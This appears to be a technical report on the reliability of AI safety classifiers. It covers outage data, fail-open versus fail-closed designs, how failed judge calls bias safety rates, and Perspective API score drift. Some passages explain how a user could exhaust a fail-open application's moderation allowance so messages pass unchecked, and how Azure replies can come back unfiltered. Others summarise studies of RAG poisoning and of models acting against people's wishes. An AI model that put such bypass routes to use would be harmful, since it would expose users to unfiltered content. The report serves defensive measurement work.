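The availability figures are higher than a plain count of outage minutes would give. The study follows OpenAI's practice of counting each minute of a partial outage as 0.3 of a minute, on the grounds that a partial outage affects relatively few users. The OpenAI API had 7,891 minutes of outage in 43 months, most of them partial, which this rule reduces to 3,340. Counting every minute in full would put availability at about 99.58 percent. The weighting makes sense for an average over all customers, but it understates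 the downtime of a customer whose calls all fail during a partial outage.

Incidents also cluster. The mean time between OpenAI API incidents was 5.64 days. If incidents occurred at random at a constant rate, the median would be about 3.9 days, but it was 1.99. Weekly incident counts at OpenAI correlated with counts from up to 12 weeks earlier, and incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. An evaluation that runs overnight may therefore encounter fewer failures than a product that people use during the day.

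The companies rarely explained what had gone wrong. Only about 6 percent of the incident reports included a postmortem.

Newer figures suggest that disruptions have become more frequent. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes Ookla's analysis of problems that US users reported on its Downdetector site. Ookla counted the days on which an AI app received more than ten times its median number of reports. Four major apps had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. However, reports from chat app users are weak evidence of how many calls fail, and a company's developer service can keep working while its app is down.

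All of this is only indirect evidence about safety classifiers. Chu, Talluri and colleagues did not treat moderation as a separate service. A moderation endpoint runs its own model and has its own rate limits, so either it or the chatbot can fail while the other works.

OpenAI's notices about its moderation endpoint show both patterns. In *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025), the company reported 90 minutes of errors in June 2025, which it told customers about only after they had ended. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) describes a partial outage of about 36 hours on November 1 and 2. Pingoru's copy of OpenAI's updates, *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), describes errors and delays that lasted a little over an hour in April 2026 and that OpenAI eased by adding capacity. The tracking site IsDown's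 summary of the same incident (2026) adds that some requests kept failing while the service recovered.

Pingoru's *API Error Rates* (2026) records that OpenAI's moderation endpoint and its main text-generation services had trouble at the same time in March 2026. An application that depends on OpenAI for both its chatbot and its safety check can lose both at once.

None of these notices gives the share of calls that failed, so "elevated" could mean one call in fifty or one in two. The November outage covered 1.7 percent of a 90-day quarter. For an application with steady traffic, it could have added at most 1.7 percentage points to that quarter's share of texts whose first call failed, and possibly far less. OpenAI warns on its status page that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types. Its developer information for the moderation model, dated June 2026,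 mentions rate limits but gives no failure rate.

### Records from inside Microsoft

Two Microsoft studies use the company's internal cloud records, which contain more detail than a status page. Neither study measures how often a safety classifier fails.

Ranganathan and colleagues examined all 156 high-severity incidents on one of the company's platforms for running AI models between April and June 2025. Engineers assigned each incident to one of four causes. About 60 percent were failures in the software that runs the models, mostly timeouts and exhausted resources. Infrastructure problems such as faulty machines accounted for 20 percent, wrongly configured models for 16 percent and operational problems for 4 percent.

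| Code | Share of the 156 incidents |
|---|---|
| 500, server error | 74% |
| 408, timeout | 10% |
| 503, service unavailable | 9% |
| 429, rate limit | 3% |
| 424, failed dependency | 3% |
| 504, gateway timeout | 1% |

These are shares of serious incidents, not of failed calls, and one incident can cause a handful of failed calls or millions. Rate limits probably account for much more than 3 percent of callers' failed calls, because a limit that works as intended doesn't lead to an incident report.

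The study gives one failure rate per request. Timeouts for one customer fell from 2.72 percent of requests in February 2025 to 0.47 percent in March, after a change to how the platform handled long requests. Ranganathan and colleagues chose this customer as an illustration, but they report similar improvements for others. A classifier that returns a short label would probably time out less often than a model writing long replies, so the figure mainly shows that a professionally run service can fail on a few percent of requests.

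*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, from June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers took general statistics from hundreds of thousands of incident records at Microsoft, then sorted a smaller set of high-severity incidents by hand. Of the hand-sorted incidents, 49.8 percent involved degraded performance and 35.7 percent involved failures to deploy a model, resource or related function. In the remaining 14.5 percent, the service returned a bad result without reporting an error.

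That last group includes malfunctioning content filters, which made up 3.8 percent of the serious incidents. Some of these filters let harmful material through, and others blocked valid prompts or replies. Microsoft's engineers have therefore dealt with the same type of fault as the wrong scores of September 2023, although the 3.8 percent cannot be converted into a share of calls.

People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen, Yan and colleagues note that users often discover the incidents with bad output. They also show an alert from one monitor, which went off if more than 4 percent of calls failed within an hour, so a steady failure rate of 2 percent would never have triggered it.

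### Three failure rates and what retries do to them

A figure such as "2 percent of calls failed" can describe three different quantities.

- The **failure rate per call** is the number of failed calls divided by all calls, including retries.
- The **failure rate per text before retries** is the share of texts whose first call failed.
- The **failure rate per text after retries** is the share of texts that still have no usable result when the application stops trying.

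Suppose an application sends 100,000 texts, each call has a 2 percent chance of failing, and the application makes up to three attempts per text. About 2,000 texts get no result on the first attempt, about 40 of those get none on the second, and about one gets none on the third. The chance that a text has no result after three attempts is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0008 percent.

This calculation assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely, which is not true during an outage. If every call fails while 2,000 of the texts arrive, and the application makes its three attempts within a few seconds, none of those 2,000 texts gets a result. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which half of all calls fail while 4,000 texts arrive.

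| Source of the failures | First call fails | Failure rate per call | No result after three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 2% | 2.0% | 0.0008% |
| Partial outage | 2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Complete outage | 2% | 5.8% | 2% |

All three services have the same failure rate before retries, but after retries the complete outage leaves 2,500 times as many texts without a result as independent failures do. Retries during an outage also fail, which raises the failure rate per call. Two applications that face the same outage can therefore have different failure rates per call because one retries more.

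Waiting longer between attempts makes their outcomes less dependent on one another, but the wait may have to be long. About 8 percent of OpenAI's incidents in the data of Chu, Talluri and colleagues took more than ten hours to resolve, and a retry one day into the outage of November 2025 could still have failed. A researcher can usually run the missing texts again later in the week, but an application can't wait that long when a user needs a reply.

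Some failures depend on the text, such as Mistral Large's refusals to score sentences with slurs, and retrying even a week later does not fix them. If 2 percent of the texts always provoke a refusal, retries cannot bring the failure rate below 2 percent. Leaving out these texts can also bias a published average, because they differ from the rest.

### Fail open or fail closed

When the retries run out, the application can deliver the message unchecked (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Suppose that 1 percent of the 100,000 messages are harmful, that a working classifier catches three quarters of those, and that an outage leaves 2,000 messages unchecked. If the application fails open, it delivers about 20 harmful messages, 15 of which the classifier would have stopped. If it fails closed, it blocks all 20 but also blocks 1,980 harmless ones.

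Failing closed also makes the product depend on the classifier's uptime. If the chatbot and the classifier are each available 99.8 percent of the time and their outages are unrelated, users can get a reply only about 99.6 percent of the time. Failing closed adds less downtime when both fail together, as OpenAI's services did in March 2026, because the chatbot would have been down anyway.

If an application fails open, users who can make the check fail can get round the filter. On OpenAI's free tier, one user who pastes in 10,000 tokens of text could use up the application's moderation allowance for that minute. An application that continues after a rate-limit error would then let everyone's messages through unchecked.

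Microsoft states that Azure OpenAI completes a request without filtering if the content filter is down or cannot finish in time. The reply, including its status code, looks normal except for an error message in the `content_filter_results` field. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message.

Checking the documented field for errors may not be enough either. In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, a post on Microsoft's developer forum, henry_coding101 (2025) shared a reply in which that field, `content_filter_results`, was empty. The error message was in another field, `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". The user had set up a blocklist to catch a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting. The list worked on prompts, but the model's reply contained the word and came back unfiltered. A program that looked for errors only in the documented field would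 have treated this reply as checked. This is one user's example from January 2025, and Microsoft may have changed the format since.

| Product | If the check does not finish | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | The reply goes through unfiltered | An error message inside a reply with code 200 |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library, default mode | The conversation continues | The check counts as "not triggered" |
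| OpenAI's Guardrails library, strict mode | The application gets an error and decides what to do | The error |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint, called directly | The application gets an error or no reply and decides what to do | The error or missing reply |

Failing open by default suits a product in which an interruption is worse than an occasional harmful message, but it is much less suitable for a children's service.

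An application can also avoid the choice by holding the message until the classifier recovers, which works for a forum post but not for a live chat, or by switching to another company's classifier. Chu, Talluri and colleagues found no correlation between the outages of different providers, so the backup should usually be available when the main service is down. However, it will not always give the same labels. An application that switched from OpenAI's endpoint to Mistral's during an outage would start flagging the praise of white nationalists that OpenAI's had let through, and would stop when the outage ended.

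## How failed calls distort published results

When a classifier gives no answer, a researcher can count the text as safe, count it as unsafe or leave it out. This choice affects the published rate and sometimes the ranking of two chatbots.

### One gap, three rates

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 chatbot replies to a safety classifier in batches of 50, and one batch fails. The classifier flags 95 of the other 950. Dropping the 50 unclassified replies, which statisticians call complete-case analysis, gives a rate of 95/950, or 10.0 percent. Counting them as safe gives 95/1,000, or 9.5 percent, and counting them as unsafe gives 145/1,000, or 14.5 percent.

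The last two figures are the best and worst cases, and the classifier's rate would have fallen somewhere between them if it had answered every time. Dropping the failures gives a figure near the bottom of that range because it amounts to assuming that the missing replies are like the rest, which would make five of the 50 unsafe.

An error of half a point would rarely change a conclusion, but the possible error grows with the share of calls that fail. Throughout the table, the classifier flags 10 percent of the replies it grades.

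| Calls that fail | Failures dropped | Failures counted as safe | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 9.9% to 10.9% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% to 14.5% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% to 28.0% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% to 55.0% |

The range is as wide as the share of missing labels. If failed calls count as safe, a chatbot whose replies often make the judge fail will look safer than one whose replies are easy to grade.

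### Judge errors recorded as "safe"

Latif and colleagues used this default in one part of their study. They tested VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight reasoning model, and three versions they had trained further for safety. To check their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, they had it grade the saved replies five times and took the majority label. The script recorded any failed judge call as "safe" and did not save the number of failures. Latif and colleagues disclose this and warn that it could make the models look safer than they are, but nobody can calculate the range without the number of failures.

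Their other figures put a loose limit on scattered errors. The judge produced 7,165 votes, five for each of 1,433 items (800 complete replies and 633 final answers), and about 25 votes differed from the majority for their item. The majority was "unsafe" for 138 items, which received 690 votes. One or two failed calls on such an item would have been recorded as "safe" votes against the majority, so at most about 25 of the 690 votes, or under 4 percent, can have been errors of this kind.

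Because failed calls defaulted to "safe", three failures among an item's five gradings would have made the majority verdict "safe", and five would have made it unanimous. An outage during all five gradings, or a text that triggered a refusal every time, would therefore look like perfect agreement. The default can inflate both the judge's measured consistency and the models' measured safety.

During training, Latif and colleagues used a scoring program with the opposite rule. If the judge failed to grade a reply, the program assigned the worst grade, which earned no reward. This rule is safer for training because a model rewarded for judge errors could learn to write replies that cause them.

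### Blocked, empty and endless replies

A label can also be missing because the chatbot under test produced nothing to grade. Latif and colleagues sent GPT-5.5 the 1,200 harmful prompts in the public AILuminate set. The model returned an empty reply to 115 of them, and OpenAI blocked another 96. The team scored all 211 as safe, which gave an unsafe rate of 2.5 percent. Among the 989 replies that the judge read, the rate was 3.0 percent. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, the same rule lowered the rate from 4.3 to 3.4 percent.

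Counting these cases as safe is easier to defend than counting judge errors as safe, because a user whose request is blocked receives nothing, while a reply that the judge failed to score may still be harmful. But the rule credits the model for blocks made by the provider's filter. The empty replies are also ambiguous, because the team capped GPT-5.5's output at 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model can use up that limit before it starts answering, so a user with a higher limit might have received an answer.

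Waibl and colleagues, by contrast, counted blocked requests as "harmful" because they were testing how well systems detect harmful text, and a block counts as a detection. Latif and colleagues were testing how often chatbots supply harmful text, which doesn't happen when a request is blocked. Each rule suits its study, but a reader who combined the two datasets without recoding the blocks would get meaningless results.

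How missing answers are counted matters far more for VibeThinker-3B, which never reached a final answer on 435 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts. The judge labelled 140 of its 765 final answers unsafe, or 18.3 percent. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7 percent, and counting them as unsafe would raise it to 47.9 percent.

Qwen2.5-3B, the model from which VibeThinker-3B was developed, answered every prompt and was unsafe on 15.5 percent of them. Dropping the missing answers makes the reasoning model look less safe than its parent, while counting them as safe makes it look safer. Latif and colleagues reject the lower unsafe rate because a missing answer is not a refusal. That is a good reason not to count missing answers as safe, but it does not show what they would have contained.

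The team found a better solution by looking at the unfinished replies. These had a median length of about 58,000 characters, compared with 4,300 for finished replies, and 87 percent of the unfinished ones repeated some passage at least three times. The model was getting stuck in loops because the team had switched off random sampling. With sampling on at a temperature of 0.6, the model finished 97 percent of its answers on a separate test of 200 prompts.

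In that test, 16.6 percent of VibeThinker-3B's answers were unsafe, against 12.3 percent for its parent model, Qwen2.5-3B. Counting VibeThinker-3B's few unfinished replies as safe would lower its rate only to 16.4 percent, so the parent model comes out safer however those replies are counted. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the first test, which used a different judge and mix of prompts.

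Some failures still produce a label. Latif and colleagues also sent requests in ciphers such as Morse code and ran every reply through a decoder before grading it. If the model had not replied in the expected cipher, the decoder produced noise, which the judge scored as not fulfilling the request. VibeThinker-1.5B, an even smaller model, fulfilled 83 percent of the plain requests but only 7 percent of those in cipher. The team points out that the model may have been unable to handle the cipher rather than refusing the requests. A count of failed calls would not reveal this problem, because every judge call returned a label.

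### Refusals that depend on the content

When a prompted judge refuses to grade a text, it is usually because of the content, as when Mistral Large refused to grade text with slurs. When Latif and colleagues compared three judges on the same chatbot replies, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes declined to score material about chemical and biological weapons and other sensitive subjects. The team dropped those items and did not publish how many were in each category.

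Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled as unsafe about 23 percent of the replies it graded, compared with 16 percent for a GPT model and 11 percent for Opus. Opus's rate could be lower partly because the replies it declined to grade were dropped. If it had declined 6 percent of the replies and all of those were unsafe, its rate on the full set would have been about 16 percent. Opus may also apply a more lenient standard, and the published figures do not show how much each explanation contributes.

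Unreadable verdicts can cluster in the same way. In Zhu's experiment with science answers, the judge gave no readable verdict on 30 of 210 answers, and all 30 belonged to three questions. Random failures would almost certainly have affected more questions. The results for the remaining 180 answers may be accurate for most of the questions, but they provide little evidence of how well the judge marks those three.

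Refusals that depend on a reply's content bias the measured rate. Suppose that 100 of the replies in the 1,000-reply example concern weapons, and the judge refuses to grade 50 of them but grades the other 950 replies.

| Topic | Replies | Graded | Flagged | Rate among graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Other | 900 | 900 | 65 | 7.2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95 | 10.0% |

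Dropping the refusals still gives an unsafe rate of 10.0 percent, but weapons replies now make up only 5 percent of the graded replies instead of 10 percent. If the refused replies are like the other weapons replies, 30 of them are unsafe too, and the rate for the whole set is 12.5 percent. The researcher can correct for this by calculating a rate for each topic and weighting it by the topic's share of the original 1,000 replies. But the correction is too small if the judge refuses the worst weapons replies and grades the mild ones, as a model trained to avoid dangerous material plausibly might.

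### Testing whether the lost cases were typical

Some researchers have investigated their missing results instead of choosing a default. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) measured how often language models that answer questions from retrieved documents repeated a false answer supported by planted passages. In one test of GPT-4o-mini, 271 of 2,982 calls (9.1 percent) still failed after reruns. The model was answering questions, not grading safety, but the missing results raise the same problem.

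Lee and Kim also asked the same questions without the planted passages, and none of those calls failed. In those calls, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 38.4 percent of the 271 lost questions and 39.5 percent of the others. A chi-squared test of the difference gave *p* = 0.78, so the lost questions were not detectably easier or harder.

With only 271 lost questions, the test is fairly imprecise. The difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so the lost questions could have been anywhere from about 7 points harder to 5 points easier. The test also uses answers given without the planted passages, so it would miss failures that the passages caused. Lee and Kim acknowledge that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient.

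Lee and Kim also report a more informative result from a condition in which they always placed the planted passages in front of the model and no calls failed. GPT-4o-mini repeated the false answer on 22.2 percent of all the questions, and the rate was still 22.2 percent when they left out the 271 lost questions. The model was therefore about as likely to repeat the false answer on the lost questions as on the rest, at least when it was certain to see the planted passages.

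Neither comparison shows what the 271 failed calls would have returned. In the test with the failures, GPT-4o-mini repeated the false answer on 19.2 percent of the 2,711 answered questions, so its rate across all the questions could be anywhere from 17.5 to 26.6 percent. With a different retrieval method and no failed calls, its rate was 21.7 percent. GPT-4o-mini's 2.5-point improvement with the first method looks odd because the other four models did slightly worse with that method, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The failed calls could explain the improvement only if nearly half of them would have returned the false answer, more than twice the rate among the answered questions. That seems unlikely given the other checks.

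Lee and Kim had more missing answers and handled them less carefully. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b hit its 256-token limit on 14 to 23 percent of the questions, depending on the test. The scoring program counted these cut-off outputs as "drift", meaning a wrong answer other than the planted one. In the condition where the model always saw the planted passages, 41.0 percent of its outputs were drift and 19.5 percent were "don't know" answers. Lee and Kim describe the model as prone to drift, though they mention that the token limit contributes to the high figure. If 23 percent of those outputs were cut off and the researchers had dropped them, drift would have fallen to 23 percent, below "don't know" answers at 25 percent. If 14 percent were cut off, drift would still have been more common, at 31 percent compared with 23 percent.

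### Looking for the cause of the failures

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) looked at why their tests had failed, rather than comparing outcomes. The team, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, placed 23 language models in 11 simulated work settings and had GPT-5 judge whether the models acted against people's wishes. The study used 628,653 samples. About 6 percent of samples failed, and another 1 percent succeeded after an automatic retry. Each sample was a whole test, including the model's actions and the judge's label, so these figures do not measure the judge's own failure rate.

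More than 95 percent of the errors came from outside infrastructure, such as the step that fetched an access key. They came in short bursts during which every new test failed. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that most of the failed tests had failed before the model wrote anything, so its behaviour could not have caused the failure. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of outcomes because it rules out a link between failure and result for most of the lost samples, even if they differed in ways nobody measured.

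Up to 5 percent of the failures remain unexplained, or about 0.3 percent of all samples. The judge found unsanctioned behaviour in 21 percent of samples, so these cases could hardly change the overall rate. They matter more for rare behaviour. For example, OpenAI's o3 had no violations in 2,201 samples of one setting. If the unexplained failures were concentrated there, the count could be missing a few violations.

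Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that failures can bias a result even when they occur completely at random. If each call has a 1 percent chance of failing, about 5 percent of five-call conversations will include a failed call, compared with about 26 percent of 30-call conversations. If models misbehave more often in long conversations, dropping the conversations with failed calls removes a larger share of the bad conversations than of the good ones.

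A burst of errors can also cause bias if similar texts are sent close together. If a researcher grades all the weapons replies in the same hour, a short outage can remove most of them, even though their content didn't cause the failures. Sending the texts in random order prevents this. Järviniemi and colleagues chose the features of each scenario at random, so a burst would have removed a random mixture of scenarios. A burst could still have removed more results for one model than for another, but they weighted each model equally in their pooled analyses.

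### Dropping failures and retrying them

Dropping failed calls is defensible when the chance of failure is unrelated to the label the classifier would have given. An expired access key or an outage during a randomly ordered run meets this condition fairly well, but refusals, timeouts on long texts and unreadable verdicts usually do not. A comparison like Lee and Kim's can expose a problem but cannot rule one out, so the error messages are worth keeping. Adjusting by topic or length, as in the weapons example, requires only that failure be unrelated to the label among texts of the same topic or length.

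Retries work when a server has failed, because the later call returns what the first would have returned, apart from ordinary run-to-run variability. They can introduce selection bias when the judge's own output causes the failure. Suppose a judge writes its reasoning first and would label a certain borderline reply unsafe half the time. In 40 percent of the runs where it would label the reply unsafe, it refuses to give a label because its reasoning has focused on the harmful content. When it would label the reply safe, it always gives the label.

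| Result of one call | Chance |
|---|---|
| Safe | 50% |
| Unsafe | 30% |
| Refusal | 20% |

A researcher who retries until a label arrives will record "unsafe" in 30 out of every 80 cases, or 37.5 percent, instead of 50 percent. The results table looks complete because every reply has a label, but the retries discarded only calls that would have returned "unsafe". If the researcher kept the result of each first call, including refusals, readers could see that this might have happened.

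If a researcher changes the request between attempts, for example by shortening a long text to avoid a timeout or sending a refused one to another judge, the new label is not strictly comparable with the others. The three judges used by Latif and colleagues labelled between 11 and 23 percent of replies unsafe, so filling the gaps in one judge's results with another's labels could move the rate in either direction. With only 50 labels missing, a person could read those replies. If the reader found 12 of them unsafe, the combined rate would be 10.7 percent, although it would mix a human standard with the classifier's.

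### What the range assumes

The range of 9.5 to 14.5 percent holds whatever the reason the calls failed, whether it was a random outage or a judge that refused only the worst replies. Each of the 50 missing labels must be either "safe" or "unsafe", and the range covers every combination, from none unsafe to all 50.

The range depends on an accurate count of the failures. That count will be too low if a program has already recorded errors as "safe" labels or a decoder has garbled replies. The range also treats the other 950 labels as correct, so it doesn't account for wrong labels from calls that succeeded.

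The range also excludes sampling error. If the 1,000 replies are a random sample of what the chatbot could write, combining the 95 percent intervals around the best and worst cases widens the range to about 7.7 to 16.7 percent. Most of that width is unnecessary if the failures came from a brief outage, because it is very unlikely that all 50 missing replies were unsafe.

When few labels are missing, the range alone can settle a comparison. If two chatbots each have 5 percent of their labels missing and their rates differ by more than 5 points when the missing labels count as safe, their order cannot change, whatever those labels would have been. With a smaller difference, the order could change. Waibl and colleagues got no readable verdict from gpt-oss-20b on about a fifth of their requests. Another system's rate would have to differ from its rate by roughly 20 points before the range alone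 could show which was higher.

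## What happens when old texts are scored again

Even a complete set of labels can be misleading if the classifier changed while researchers were collecting them. The best-documented case is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit often retrained without telling its users.

### The same sentences in 2020 and 2023

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 English sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. It contains 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, based on scores obtained before September 2020. Each sentence was then cut in two, and both halves were scored. The first half is a prompt for a language model to continue, and counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

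In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the dataset with Perspective in February 2023.

| | Published scores | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Whole sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |

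The paper reports a net fall of 49 percent in toxic prompts, and later work repeats that figure, but its published counts give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Pozzobon and colleagues do not report repeated runs at either date, so they had no measure of Perspective's run-to-run variability. Random variation is very unlikely to explain this result, though, because it changes labels in both directions and would not lower the average of 100,000 scores by a tenth of the scale.

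Some of the new scores look like corrections. The phrase "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Several prompts containing unusual compound obscenities rose from about 0.1 to well above 0.5. Drift can therefore make a classifier more accurate while making its new scores incomparable with its old ones. However, these examples come from a list of the largest changes, so they do not show that most changes were improvements.

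### A benchmark with a different order

HELM is a public benchmark that adds new language models over time. In its toxicity test, each model continues the same 1,000 prompts five times, and HELM reports the share of continuations that Perspective labels toxic. HELM scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score.

In April 2023, less than six months after HELM became public, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations of all 37 models. The toxic share changed for 13 models, but the rank changed for 24, because a model's rank can change when other models' shares do. The toxic share of OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent, and the model rose from 35th to 23rd (first is the least toxic). Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1 percent but dropped three places.

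A small change in rate could move a model twelve places, because many models had rates within a percentage point or two of one another. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a rate near 10 percent is between about 0.4 and 1 point, depending on how similar a model's five continuations are, so the order of models with close rates was uncertain from the start. Rescoring usually lowered the older results and left the newest unchanged, which means that drift had tended to bias the original ranking against models that joined early.

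### Old scores in new papers

The same problem affects papers that propose ways to make language models less toxic. These papers often reuse the published scores of earlier methods instead of scoring the earlier outputs again.

Comparing scores from different versions of Perspective can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose the 2021 version flagged 12 percent of an old method's outputs, while the 2023 version flags 9 percent of a new method's outputs and only 8 percent of the same old outputs. The new method looks better if its score is compared with the old method's 2021 score, but the old method does better when the 2023 version scores both.

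Pozzobon and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a paper on a method called UDDIA, which a conference had accepted a couple of months earlier. The scores for the competing methods came from a 2021 paper. The main measure was the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts. After rescoring, UDDIA's result fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent, but it looked more toxic relative to the other methods than it had in the published comparison, while an older method called DAPT looked relatively less toxic. Because the methods' scores did not all change by the same amount, subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores would not have corrected the comparison.

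Old labels on the prompts cause a further error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many still group the prompts by their 2020 labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both the prompts and the continuations, the models looked more toxic than when they rescored the continuations alone, especially in the toxic group. This is probably because the 2023 version labels only the harsher prompts as toxic, and harsher prompts lead to more toxic continuations.

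### After Perspective closes

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identified 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

Perspective has never offered a public version number, so nobody outside Jigsaw can reproduce the 2020 scores. Researchers can still score old and new texts together with the current version, as Pozzobon and colleagues did, but only until the service shuts down. In 2027, a researcher won't be able to score a new chatbot on the same scale as an old one, check a suspicious published score, or test for a suspected bias by scoring edited versions of a sentence.

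Between May 22 and August 28, 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent the texts of 77 datasets to Perspective and published scores for 5.9 million of them. They included the time of each query because no version number was available. Four percent of the records received no score, mostly because Perspective does not support their language. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so anyone can compare that dataset's 2020 scores with those of 2026.

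The archive covers one summer, so it cannot show when scores changed in earlier years, and it has no scores for texts written later. But it may help answer a question the 2023 study left open, about how much Perspective's scores varied from call to call. Two German datasets appear twice because each has two public releases, and Hartmann and colleagues describe the copies as independently scored. Comparing the scores in the roughly 13,000 duplicated records could help measure that variation.

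For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. Researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later, with only small numerical differences from hardware and batching.

### Dated names and the "latest" alias

Users of OpenAI's moderation endpoint can choose between the alias omni-moderation-latest and the pinned version from September 2024, a choice Perspective's users never had. OpenAI says that pinned versions, which it calls snapshots, keep "performance and behavior" consistent. It doesn't promise this for the alias, so its warning about recalibration matters most to developers who use the alias.

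The alias appears to have been steady so far. In June 2026, OpenAI still named the September 2024 version as its Moderation API model. Waibl and colleagues, who used the alias, found almost the same detection rate in two tests about six months apart. Developers can't predict from this when the next upgrade will come.

The service's reply may not show an upgrade either. OpenAI's *Create moderation* page describes the reply's `model` field as the model that produced the results, but its sample reply contains the alias. If live replies follow the sample, a log will show "latest" before and after an upgrade. To check whether the alias has moved, a developer can send the same texts under both names. If the scores differ by more than they do between repeated calls to one name, the two names probably lead to different models.

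Upgrades can also change the scale of the scores. After OpenAI released a new moderation model in early 2024, users complained of oddly low scores, and one reported that OpenAI had flagged a text for threatening harassment at a score of only 0.375. A developer using their own cut-off of 0.5 would have let that text through. These reports are anecdotal, but they illustrate why it is useful to log OpenAI's own flag as well as the scores. If the scores shift while the flags stay the same, the upgrade has probably changed the scale more than how the model classifies the texts.

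A pinned model can be used only until the provider stops accepting requests for it. OpenAI announces a shutdown date for each model it retires. The months between the announcement and the shutdown are the last chance to score the same texts with both the old model and its replacement.

A version number in a model's name also doesn't guarantee that the hosting company is running that version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI. On January 29, 2026, Together redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who read the changelog would have known about the change. Together also hosts Llama Guard 4, though nothing suggests that it has redirected requests for that model.

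### Choosing texts to monitor

Users who cannot rely on announcements can check for drift by sending the service a fixed set of texts at regular intervals. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the maintainers of benchmarks such as HELM rescore a control set whenever they add a new model and, if the set's scores have changed, rescore all the earlier models too.

Many of the texts should be close to the cut-off. If an update lowers every score by 0.05 and the cut-off is 0.50, only texts that used to score between 0.50 and 0.55 change label. With nine texts per 1,000 in each 0.01 of the scale, as in the earlier example, a random set of 400 contains about 18 texts that change label. A set of 400 spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.60 contains 100.

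The borderline set is therefore good for detecting a change in the classifier but poor for estimating the effect on a product, since a quarter of its labels would change, compared with 4.5 percent in ordinary traffic. A random sample of real traffic gives the second figure. The set also needs some plainly harmful and plainly harmless texts from each category, because scores far from the cut-off can cross it too. The score for the sentence about the Indonesian football club did so, though it was far from the cut-off at both dates.

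A tester should choose the borderline texts by their average score over several calls. The service flags some texts by chance on any one call, so a set of texts flagged on a single call would get fewer flags on the next run even if nothing had changed.

### A paired test with numbers

Before looking for drift, the tester needs to know how much the labels vary without it. Suppose two runs in March on the same 400 borderline texts typically disagree on 18 of them. The tester then compares a March run with one from September.

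| | Safe in September | Unsafe in September |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in March | 174 | 12 |
| Unsafe in March | 34 | 180 |

The service flagged 214 texts in March and 192 in September. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 46 texts whose labels changed. Without drift, each of them was as likely to change in one direction as in the other, so about 23 should have gone each way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

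(34 − 12)² / (34 + 12) = 484 / 46 = 10.5

If nothing has drifted and the texts change independently, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time and reaches 10.5 about 0.1 percent of the time. The tester therefore has good evidence of a shift towards "safe". (When only a couple of dozen labels have changed, an exact binomial calculation is more accurate than this approximation.)

A test that treated the two totals as if they came from different texts would not have detected the change. Comparing 214 out of 400 with 192 out of 400 this way gives a *p*-value of about 0.12, because differences between texts count as noise. A paired test removes that noise by comparing each text's two scores.

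Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A tester who runs one test a month at the 5 percent significance level has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent. Using a 0.4 percent level lowers that chance to about 5 percent, and the September result would still be significant.

### Why both dates need repeated runs

McNemar's test detects only a net shift in labels. If an update had switched 23 labels in each direction, the statistic would have been zero, even though more than a tenth of the labels had changed. Repeated runs can reveal such a change.

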